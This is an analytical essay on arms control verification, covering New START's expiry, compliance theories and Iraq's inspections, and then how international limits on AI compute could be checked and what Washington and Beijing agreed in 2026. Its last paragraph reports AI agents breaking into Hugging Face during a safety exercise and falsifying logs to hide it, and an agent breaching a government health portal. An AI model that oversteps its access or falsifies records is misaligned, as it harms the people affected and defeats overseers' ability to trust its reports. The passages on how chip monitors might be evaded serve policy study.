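New START was due to expire on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides keep to its limits for another year, but his offer did not include a return to inspections. President Trump first said it sounded "like a good idea", according to an NTI fact sheet, but in January he told the *New York Times* that if the treaty expired, it expired, and that "We'll just do a better agreement." Krass's chapter mentions a historian's term, "onus-shifting", for proposals a government makes knowing the other side will refuse. Putin's offer may have been partly onus-shifting, but Trump's first reaction shows that a refusal was not certain.

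Members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) opposed keeping the treaty's limits, writing in a January letter to the Secretary of State that Russia had repeatedly violated New START while the treaty constrained the United States. But the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American side in the New START negotiations, told a congressional committee that Russia could quickly pull ahead in adding warheads to its missiles if the United States ignored the offer and began expanding its own force.

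New START expired without a replacement. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Any such deal produced little. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. According to NTI's *New START Has Expired*, the expiry also ended the yearly American reports on Russian compliance, which had been a public source of information about Russian forces.

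Each government blames the other. *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said the United States had let the treaty lapse because it was ready to use its spare nuclear capacity. The Trump administration says it wants a new treaty that also limits China, and in February its officials called for talks among all three countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*. Both explanations can be true, because a limit agreed with Russia alone is less useful to the United States as China's arsenal grows, and adding warheads to existing missiles is the quickest way for the United States to respond.

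In October 2026 the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no basis for resuming arms control talks with the United States, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков* (2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", in the words of Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration contains no limits, inspections or dates. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) saw one hopeful sign in Xi's statement, which left out China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before it will negotiate. But Trump said on the morning of the meeting that when he asked China to stop building, it asked him to give up 2,000 American weapons, which he said was hard for him to do.

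On 5 December the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said he did not think returning to the old treaties would be useful. According to Interfax's *Лавров не считает, что возвращение к старым договорам по контролю над вооружениями*, he complained that the United States insists on including China but will not count the weapons of its allies Britain and France. TASS's *Russian foreign minister outlines Moscow’s stance on Ukraine, nuclear security* adds that he questioned the value of new talks with the United States because successive American governments had withdrawn from earlier agreements, an objection that, like the others, does not concern verification.

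## Whether willingness must come before verification

Lavrov's objections fit most of the cases so far, in which the instruments worked about as well as needed and the agreement failed for another reason. One possible explanation is that verification only gives governments information, and governments act on information only when it is in their interest, so verification can't save a treaty that one of the parties does not want. Both premises are roughly right, but each has exceptions, and the conclusion is too strong.

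### What the machinery does besides inform

Theorists have mostly accepted the first premise. Dai notes that since the mid-1980s a simple model, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, has shaped most work on international institutions. In that model, an institution helps by reporting who complied, so that governments can respond to cheating or at least remember it. But Krass argues in the SIPRI book that politics is far more likely to shape how states interpret evidence than to be changed by it, because states, like people, use evidence to confirm what they already think.

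But inspectors also make a hidden weapon less useful to a party that cheats, and they expose the host's other secrets. Verification can therefore change the value of cheating (T) and the value of complying (C), as well as the chance of detection (p).

Verification can even change the chance that a violation draws a response (q). *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes a case from shipping, taken from the political scientist Ronald Mitchell. From 1954 governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but for more than twenty years tankers discharged between three and thirty times the limit. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate ballast tanks instead. Port officials could now check a ship's certificate and bar or detain a ship without one. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more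 than a typical fine. Owners had strong reasons not to fit the tanks, but nearly all of them did.

The new rule made violations easy to see and gave the power to punish them to officials who lost little by using it. Arms control has no close equivalent, because the port officials were punishing companies rather than states, and no comparable official can seize a state's missile factory.

### Chayes and Chayes: most violations are not deliberate

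Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under-secretary of the US Air Force, are well-known critics of the second premise. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) assumes that states tend to keep their treaties. They admit that nobody can prove this with statistics, because it is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they think the opposite claim, that states keep treaties only when it suits them, is just as hard to test. That criticism is fair, since one can nearly always find some interest that a government was serving.

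Chayes and Chayes think states seldom break treaties on purpose. Often the text is ambiguous, and sometimes the government can't do what it promised. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the banned chemicals, and most of the rest were developing countries that needed technical help to do so. Other treaties require changes that take years. The remedies are clearer rules, assistance and sustained discussion. Chayes and Chayes think a treaty can survive a good deal of minor non-compliance, and they compare treaties to American speed limits, which the police enforce only against drivers who exceed them by a wide margin.

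They also deny that governments arrive at a negotiation with fixed interests. Before the United States takes a position on an arms treaty, half a dozen agencies argue over it, sometimes for years, and the officials who win the argument may later have to carry out the treaty. Once the treaty is in force, anyone who proposes violating it outright has to persuade colleagues who routinely follow its rules.

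Their best evidence is the Reagan administration's missile defence programme. The administration wanted to test defences in space, but Congress insisted on the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty, which banned such tests. The Defense Department set up a legal unit that checked every planned test against detailed internal rules. These rules were classified and often depended on design features that no outsider could observe. The administration therefore kept to a limit it disliked, at least by its own reading, although the Soviet Union could not have verified this. Congress and the Pentagon's lawyers restrained the administration, which a model with a single decision-maker on each side can't capture.

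Chayes and Chayes are less convincing on deliberate cheating. They write that, apart from the Krasnoyarsk radar, the Soviet violations in the annual American reports were all contestable. But Yeltsin had admitted to the Soviet biological weapons programme the year before they wrote, and nobody could blame that programme on unclear wording or a lack of means to comply. They also concede most of what the thesis requires when they say that, if violations of a treaty are endemic, the original bargain probably did not reflect the interests of the governments bound by it.

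### Downs, Rocke and Barsoom: states sign easy treaties

Downs and his co-authors accept that compliance is generally good and that governments rarely punish violations, but they deny that this makes punishment unnecessary. They explain why with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and at fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds equally few in both, and concludes that orchestras don't need to rehearse. She doesn't consider that her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

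Governments seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect somebody to break, so a fair comparison of treaties has to account for how difficult each one is. Downs and colleagues call this difficulty the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

They show why depth matters with a model of two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, so deterring cheating takes a longer punishment. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if a country that cheats can expect two periods of retaliation. Even if retaliation would last forever, the deepest treaty that holds cuts tariffs by only about 37 percent. In the notation used earlier, a deeper treaty raises the fraction (T − C) / (T − R), so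 it needs a higher pq.

Most Cold War arms treaties were shallow by this measure. The 1972 Interim Agreement froze land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II required cuts in launchers and bombers but left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Neither government had much to gain by breaking these limits.

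The later treaties on intermediate-range missiles (INF), long-range missiles and conventional forces in Europe required much deeper cuts, and had no formal penalties either. Downs and colleagues are unsure how to interpret them. They suggest that the cuts may look deeper than they were because they are measured against the behaviour of a Soviet system that no longer existed. This explanation fits the agreements of the early 1990s but is weaker for the INF Treaty, which the two sides signed four years before the Soviet Union collapsed and under which the United States also gave up more than 800 missiles.

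They also think political leaders often want weak penalties, because they expect to break the rules occasionally when a powerful industry demands it. Their example is trade, but the American law that lets the president refuse a challenge inspection looks similar. They concede that new technology, changing prices, new ideas and changes of government have produced more cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. On this view, governments mostly become willing for reasons that treaty drafters do not control.

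In the arms control cases, each side of this debate is right about different violations. Most recorded disputes were the kind Chayes and Chayes describe, such as those over the unfamiliar silos of 1973 and the X-rays at Votkinsk, and the parties resolved many of them by talking. But the violations that did the most damage, including Germany's secret rearmament and the Soviet biological programme, were deliberate.

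### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray went further than either side: he thought the main problem was the motives of the people who wanted weapons, not the weapons themselves. *Arms Control Does Not Control Arms* (1993), his essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, compares modern limits on the spread of weapons to an edict of 455, in which the Roman emperor Marcian banned arms exports to the barbarians.

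According to LibraryCat's summary, the main idea of Gray's book *House of Cards* is the Arms Control Paradox, in which the more two countries want to fight, the less interest they will have in limiting their weapons. Bauer puts it more bluntly, saying that arms control is impossible when needed and unnecessary when possible. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) applies the argument to the present day and accuses Americans of assuming that their opponents share their goals.

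Gray is right only if serious rivals are hardly ever in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each state would gain by cheating on a limit (T greater than C) but does better when both keep it than in an open race (C greater than R). A limit is both useful and possible in that case. It is unnecessary if neither state would gain by cheating (T no greater than C), and impossible if either would do at least as well in an open race (C no greater than R).

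Hostile states can still be willing to limit their arms. According to *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, the original case for arms control held that the superpowers had major reasons to cooperate on military policy, even though common sense expected the most conflict there. Enemies can both lose from an arms race or from a war that neither intended. American and Russian inspectors kept visiting each other's missile bases for six years after Russia seized Crimea. Nor do enemies need the same goals, as Trachtenberg implies. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements, such as the ABM Treaty, served several purposes at once. Japan and the United States accepted naval limits in 1922 for different reasons.

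Gray could answer that the agreements between real enemies were shallow, and the evidence from Downs and colleagues helps his case. The superpowers made deep cuts only after Gorbachev had begun to change Soviet policy. I would make the weaker claim that the more hostile two states are, the less a treaty can require of them.

### How verification could make a government willing

The main reason to doubt the thesis, raised by UNIDIR and VERTIC, is that verification may itself make governments willing. It could do this by reducing their fear of being cheated, helping a treaty's supporters at home, or making a response easier to justify.

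Monitoring alone can make a fearful government willing to sign. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 6, a race at 2, and disarming while its rival secretly does not at −10. If it puts the chance of such cheating at 30 percent, signing without inspectors is worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 1.2 on average, so it prefers the race. If inspectors would always catch the cheating in time to return to an even race, signing is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8, so it signs. Satellites improved between the failed missile talks of 1964 and the agreements of 1972, and this probably helped partly by reducing the fear of cheating. American military leaders also valued the information for its own sake. Chayes and Chayes report that Defense Department witnesses repeatedly told Congress that treaties gave them the predictability they needed to plan their forces.

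This works only for a government that already prefers mutual restraint to a race.

The evidence on domestic supporters is mixed. A president who needs 67 votes in the Senate can use good verification to win over doubters, as Nitze tried to do for the INF Treaty. But senators also favored that treaty because the Soviet Union was giving up far more missiles than the United States. Judging by the Pentagon's legal unit, a treaty can create officials whose job is to defend it, but they could not save the ABM Treaty in 2001, when a president decided that the limit no longer suited the United States.

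The best evidence that inspectors make a response easier to justify comes from Iraq.

### Iraq, 1991–2003

After a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April, required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and anything it could use to make a nuclear weapon, but let it keep its conventional forces. The job of finding and destroying the weapons went to a new UN Special Commission, led by the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear plants.

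Iraq's government did not want to disarm. Johan Molander, who took part in the commission's work, describes its first year in a chapter of Tanner's UN study. Iraq made no great effort to hide its chemical weapons but consistently concealed its nuclear programme. In June 1991 Iraqi guards fired warning shots at inspectors who had found nuclear equipment at Fallujah. In September they held a whole team in a Baghdad car park.

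The inspectors had unusual advantages. They could go anywhere without notice, and they had their own helicopters and aircraft, weekly high-altitude photographs, and intelligence from several governments. By the end of 1991 they had completed 23 inspection missions to about 120 sites. They had exposed three separate uranium enrichment programmes and an advanced bomb design. The IAEA's routine inspections before the war had detected none of these. The inspectors had also overseen the destruction of 62 ballistic missiles and four "super-guns", giant cannon meant to fire over very long distances.

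Threats of force produced much of Iraq's compliance. In February 1992 Iraq refused to destroy many pieces of missile-making equipment. The Security Council declared it in serious breach of the ceasefire, and American warships moved in the Gulf. On 19 March Iraq gave in and also declared missiles and launchers it had been hiding.

The discoveries also made the Council more united. It had not been unanimous on Resolution 687, but later in 1991 even Cuba and Yemen went along with two further resolutions that tightened the inspections. Molander thinks the exposure of a secret bomb programme in a country that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty impressed governments that might otherwise have sympathised with Iraq. Inspectors had raised the chance of a response by what they found. (Molander had worked for the commission and may have been inclined to credit it, but the votes are a matter of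 record.)

In the following years the inspectors supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions and accounted for all but two of the 819 Scud missiles Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. Iraq denied having made biological weapons until 1995, when the inspectors' evidence and the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, forced it to admit making them. In 1996 the inspectors had Iraq's main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, demolished.

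### Why cooperation ended in 1998

By October 1997 the Security Council could agree only to threaten Iraqi officials with travel restrictions, and five of its fifteen members, including Russia, France and China, abstained even on that. All three wanted a way to end the sanctions, which had impoverished ordinary Iraqis, and Russia and France also wanted Iraqi contracts. Molander had wrongly expected the Council to stay united while Saddam Hussein was in power, because he thought no government would want to give such a ruler the benefit of the doubt.

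Meanwhile, Iraq was losing its reason to comply, because it had less reason to expect that disarming would end the sanctions. Under Resolution 687, Iraq could sell its oil freely once it had disarmed. But in March 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. On 31 October 1998, President Clinton signed a law that made it US policy to support Saddam Hussein's removal.

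On the same day, Iraq ended all cooperation with the commission. It reversed this decision in November, when American bombers were already on their way. In December Ekéus's successor, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still obstructing the inspectors. The inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Iraq did not let inspectors back in until November 2002.

Officials in several countries wrongly assumed that Iraq had used those four years to rebuild its weapons. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had destroyed most of its hidden stocks that summer, after the early inspections proved more thorough than its leaders had expected. The team thought Saddam Hussein had meant to resume some of the work once sanctions ended. Iraq could not prove that it had complied, because he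 had destroyed the weapons without witnesses or proper records, and he was reluctant to let Iran know how weak he was.

Iraq is the strongest evidence against the thesis. Its government wanted forbidden weapons but gave them up because of inspectors, and still had not rebuilt them twelve years later. In terms of the compliance condition, sanctions and the threat of bombing made an open race (R) much worse for Iraq than disarmament, at least while it still hoped sanctions would end. The inspectors told the Council when to apply pressure. Neither inspections nor pressure would have achieved much alone, though the four years without inspectors suggest that sanctions and the fear of attack could keep Iraq disarmed for a while.

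The argument's conclusion has to change, because other governments can use verification machinery to enforce a limit on an unwilling state if they are willing and able to coerce it. Something similar happened in Germany after the London ultimatum of 1921, and in both countries the pressure weakened once the victors disagreed.

This method would be very hard to use on a major power. Iraq had just lost a war, had neither nuclear weapons nor a veto in the Security Council, and earned nearly all its foreign currency from oil, which other countries could refuse to buy. Bombing a nuclear power for shutting out inspectors could start a war far worse than the violation, so the threat would not be believable. Sanctions on a very large economy would also hurt the countries that imposed them. For such a state, R depends mostly on the state's own strength rather than on what inspectors report.

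### What 31 agreements can and cannot show

Case studies make it easy to choose convenient cases, so a larger sample might be a better test. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements at a research workshop in April 2026. They took the agreements from a database of 128 maintained by the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University.

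Each agreement gets a score from 0 to 100, based on six features:

- how many verification mechanisms it has
- how much inspectors may see
- whether inspections happen automatically or the host can delay or refuse them
- how many stages of a weapon's life they cover
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether the agreement provides for national technical means

The first two features have a weight of 2.0 and the next two 1.5. The last two count for less because Wan and colleagues consider them part of the institutional setting rather than direct checks on weapons. The weights are judgements, and readers can change them in an online tool.

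| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

Wan and colleagues found that governments verify more dangerous weapons more strictly, by about 14 points on average, but with large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, covers some of the most dangerous weapons and scores very low. Wan and colleagues conclude that politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union could demand strict checks because they had equal reason and ability to do so. This fits the thesis that willingness must come before verification, but it is an interpretation of the results, since none of the six features measures political conditions.

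The score also reflects a treaty's text rather than how governments carried it out. New START scores 56.8 even though no inspections took place under it after early 2020.

Judging by the top four, agreements with high scores may be less likely to last. START I ran its full term, but the INF Treaty collapsed, the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, and New START expired without a replacement. The Antarctic Treaty, which is not among the top four, has been in force since 1961. Rivals demand strict verification because they distrust each other and because the weapons matter. Both of those also make a treaty more likely to fail, so this pattern doesn't show that inspections cause failure.

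Selection can also make inspections look more effective than they are. Suppose that 50 treaties are between governments that want the limit and 50 are between governments that do not. Suppose also that 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second survive, and that inspections make no difference. If 40 of the willing pairs but only 10 of the unwilling pairs accept strict inspections, then 34 of the 50 strictly inspected treaties will survive, against 16 of the other 50, and strict inspections will appear to double a treaty's chance of survival.

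More data of the same kind won't fix this. *Who Watches?*, another study from the workshop, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, finds that the best predictor of the type of inspection is whether an agreement has two parties or many. The number of parties, the weapons and the state of relations therefore tend to vary with the inspections. A database of agreements also leaves out those that governments never reached, such as the Baruch Plan, which proposed far-reaching inspections. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Programme* (2026) lists a study of whether strict verification deters governments from joining. If it does, the strictly verified treaties that exist are even less typical.

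A better test would compare the same governments under the same limit before and after inspections stopped for some unrelated reason. That has happened at least twice. New START's limits apparently held, or nearly held, for almost six years after the pandemic halted inspections. Russia developed a forbidden missile after the INF inspections expired on schedule. The loss of inspectors was probably not the main cause, because Russia had come to dislike that treaty and American intelligence detected the missile anyway.

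## Limits on AI computing power: what could be checked and who wants it

No government has accepted an international limit on AI compute, so nobody can compare behaviour before and after inspections, as they can with New START. But engineers have worked out in some detail how inspectors could check compliance with such a limit, and in 2026 American and Chinese officials said a lot about whether they would want one.

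### Why limit computing power?

An AI model consists mainly of weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it responds to a question. In a training run, thousands of chips adjust those numbers for weeks or months until the model performs well on its training data. Developers measure the size of a run in operations, which are individual additions or multiplications. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each word, or piece of a word, in the training data. Training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion of these words or pieces therefore takes about 10^26 operations.

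A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose a systemic risk. In 2023 President Biden ordered American companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An international agreement could apply similar rules above a threshold, or could ban larger training runs.

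A run of that size takes a lot of equipment. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second but runs at 40 percent of that in practice. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours, or a little over three months on 30,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site needs about 42 megawatts throughout. A government could remove a few flasks of nerve agent in the five days before a challenge inspection, but could not easily remove this much equipment.

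Satellites can photograph a large data centre, and its power lines reveal it. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises inspectors to track the chips rather than search for secret buildings. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count them close to where they are made. A covert data centre may be hard to find. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites, so a violator might not need a large building.

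### Counting chips and checking what they do

The simplest check is an inventory. Inspectors visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this immediately if they let inspectors in. The hard part is establishing the starting figure, as it was in Germany after 1919. The figure would be wrong if smugglers had already moved some chips.

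Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, but a government that extracted the key could have another machine answer in its place.

Inspectors who know where the chips are still need a way to check what they are used for. The operator would keep a record of every job, and inspectors would repeat a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust, to confirm that the record is true. The operator would also have to show that the chip-hours not accounted for in the record are too few for a forbidden run.

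The share of computing work that inspectors must confirm rises with the number of chips a country has. One data centre with 30,000 chips supplies about 130 million chip-hours in six months. A run of 10^26 operations needs 69 million chip-hours, so inspectors can rule it out by confirming a little under half of the centre's work. Ten such centres supply 1.3 billion chip-hours. If a violator can spread the run across all ten, inspectors have to confirm about 95 percent of their work.

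Limiting the cables between chips could spare inspectors some of this work, because they would need to examine the wiring but not the code. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a finished model answering questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still run existing models but would be nearly useless for a large distributed training run.

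*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) groups the verification options into six layers. Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a violator would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected log of its work | Governments may not trust the manufacturer |
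| Network taps | Separate devices check the data passing between chips against the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how hard the chips worked | A cheat may design jobs to mislead them |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Loyal staff may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Some people lie well |
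| National intelligence | Each government uses spies, intercepts and hacking | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

The last three layers need no new technology, and governments have used all of them before. Some of the chip features are already common because companies want them for ordinary computer security. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the first three layers until engineers make substantial progress. When they wrote, nobody had built or stress-tested many of the devices. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about one design, a tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip. They thought engineers could develop and test it in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

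Scher and Thiergart add that access can often substitute for technology, since an inspector who may walk in and read the code needs fewer sensors. They conclude that verifying many agreements is probably feasible, and they state that their analysis assumes "substantial political will" for cooperation. That assumption is reasonable for an engineering study, but it means the conclusion applies only to governments that already want an agreement.

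### What a threshold misses

A threshold limits the computing used to train a model, but governments worry about what the model can do. Better training methods weaken the connection between the two. Suppose developers find ways each year to train an equally capable model with a third of the computing. After two years, a model that once needed 10^26 operations needs a ninth as many, and its developer can train it legally. Lowering the threshold to match would make the inspectors' job harder, because the forbidden run would then take only 7.7 million chip-hours. In the example with ten data centres, inspectors would have to confirm more than 99 percent of the work.

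Developers can also improve a model without a new training run above the threshold. They can train a finished model further on particular tasks, or let it use more computing power for each answer. In distillation, they train a new model on a stronger one's answers, which can take far less computing power than training the stronger model did. A spy who steals a model's weights needs no training run. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on the first, largest stage of training but concede that agreements may eventually have to cover the later stages and the use of finished models.

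Baker and colleagues distinguish verifying a limit from showing that it reduces the danger. The second task would remain even if inspectors established beyond doubt that a training run stayed under the limit. What Nitze called a "militarily significant" violation is hard to define here because nobody knows in advance which capability will appear at which size of run. The launcher limits in SALT I had the same weakness.

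### What an inspector could take away

Inspecting a data center can give away more than inspecting a missile base, where an inspector may learn where to aim but can't take the missile. A model's weights are a computer file, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. The code and training data would show a rival how to train its own models more cheaply, and the customers' data may be sensitive too. A tour of the building would also reveal which power lines and cooling plants to attack. This is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, and it gets worse as inspectors ask for more detail. Counting chips reveals little that satellites and sales records don't, but confirming what the chips computed normally requires access to the code.

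The proposed solution is to have a machine process the secret information and report only whether the operator complied. Some Nvidia chips can already run a program in a sealed mode, which lets both sides approve the program beforehand without either seeing the other's data. An inspector could test a model this way without obtaining a copy. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state, and they call the trusted computers needed to repeat sample jobs "a tall order." Each government would have to believe that the other had not tampered with those computers.

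Trust in the manufacturer is even more awkward. American companies design the best AI chips, so with built-in monitoring, Chinese officials would have to rely on hardware from the country they are trying to catch up with. American officials would have the same doubts about Chinese chips. Baker and colleagues also warn about devices that can both monitor a chip and switch it off. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, but a government that fears sabotage may prefer a device that cannot shut the chip down at all.

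### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments were discussing AI before Trump's second term. They held their first formal talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the talks concerned a different danger, the misuse of powerful AI models by criminals and terrorists. Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software, and banks were making urgent repairs. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that the delegations planned a protocol of best practices to prevent such misuse. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was interested because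 the United States was ahead, and he doubted there would be talks if China were leading.

The first formal US-China dialogue on AI under Trump took place in the United States that September. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that it was part of the eighth round of trade talks. Xi then came to Washington. On the morning of their meeting, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is," and that China did too. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) reported that at the White House, Xi put AI first among the subjects to discuss and said it must always stay under human control.

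The summit produced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Official American documents call the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump dislikes the word "artificial." Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance." Wang Zichen, a Chinese analyst, was more optimistic. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), he interpreted the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make relations more durable.

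The channel resembles a consultative commission without a treaty, since neither government has promised to limit anything. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo points out that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release, and that the two sides should have no illusions about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI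 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

That understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is hard to see how anyone could, since a satellite can't show whether an officer thought about a machine's recommendation or simply approved it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. The two governments gave up little by making this promise, and it leaves nothing to inspect, so it is almost no evidence of whether they would accept a limit that others could check.

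The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Neither government appears to have published any results by 5 December.

### The chip restrictions and the gap

The United States already limits Chinese computing power without China's consent. In November the best AI chip Chinese companies could buy under an American licence was Nvidia's H200, which is not Nvidia's most advanced chip. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, including those they rent in other countries' data centres. It also tightened checks on exports to several countries, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

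The next day Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American measures "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" in Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. Bessent explained the weak trade in H200s differently, saying Chinese companies were ordering few because China was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind."

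The size of the American lead depends on what one measures. In September, Trump put it at a year or a year and a half, apparently meaning AI as a whole. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. One site can't represent a whole country, but the gap in computing does look much wider than the gap in models. Efficient methods, rented foreign chips and distillation from American models could all help explain the difference.

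These restrictions affect what an agreement would have to offer. They slow Chinese progress, so the American government gets part of the benefit of a limit on China without accepting any limit itself. In the compliance condition, this raises the American payoff from an open race (R). Scher and Thiergart similarly say that international cooperation may be unnecessary, at least for a while, if export controls and strong protection of model weights preserve the American lead. The restrictions make a race less attractive to China, but they also give Chinese officials a reason to see any American proposal to count chips as another attempt to hold their country back.

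### Dangers that both governments face

People who think the two governments share an interest in limits usually cite three dangers, but only one is a direct reason to limit computing power.

The talks in May were about misuse by third parties. A criminal group with a model that finds software weaknesses could attack Chinese banks as easily as American ones, so both governments gain if developers guard their models well. But the governments can cooperate on this and still train larger models as fast as they like. An agreement on security or on testing before release would address the danger more directly than a cap on chips.

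The incident channel is meant to reduce the danger of surprise. An AI system might attack a hospital or power grid by accident, and the victim's government might think the other government had ordered the attack. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology says the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis, in a post titled *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). A hotline requires so little of each government that both can want one while preferring a race in everything else, much as the superpowers did.

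Loss of control is different, because a slower pace of training might reduce the risk. Reuters reported, according to VOA, that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These systems did limited damage, but the fear is that a much more capable system would do the same kind of thing and nobody could stop it.

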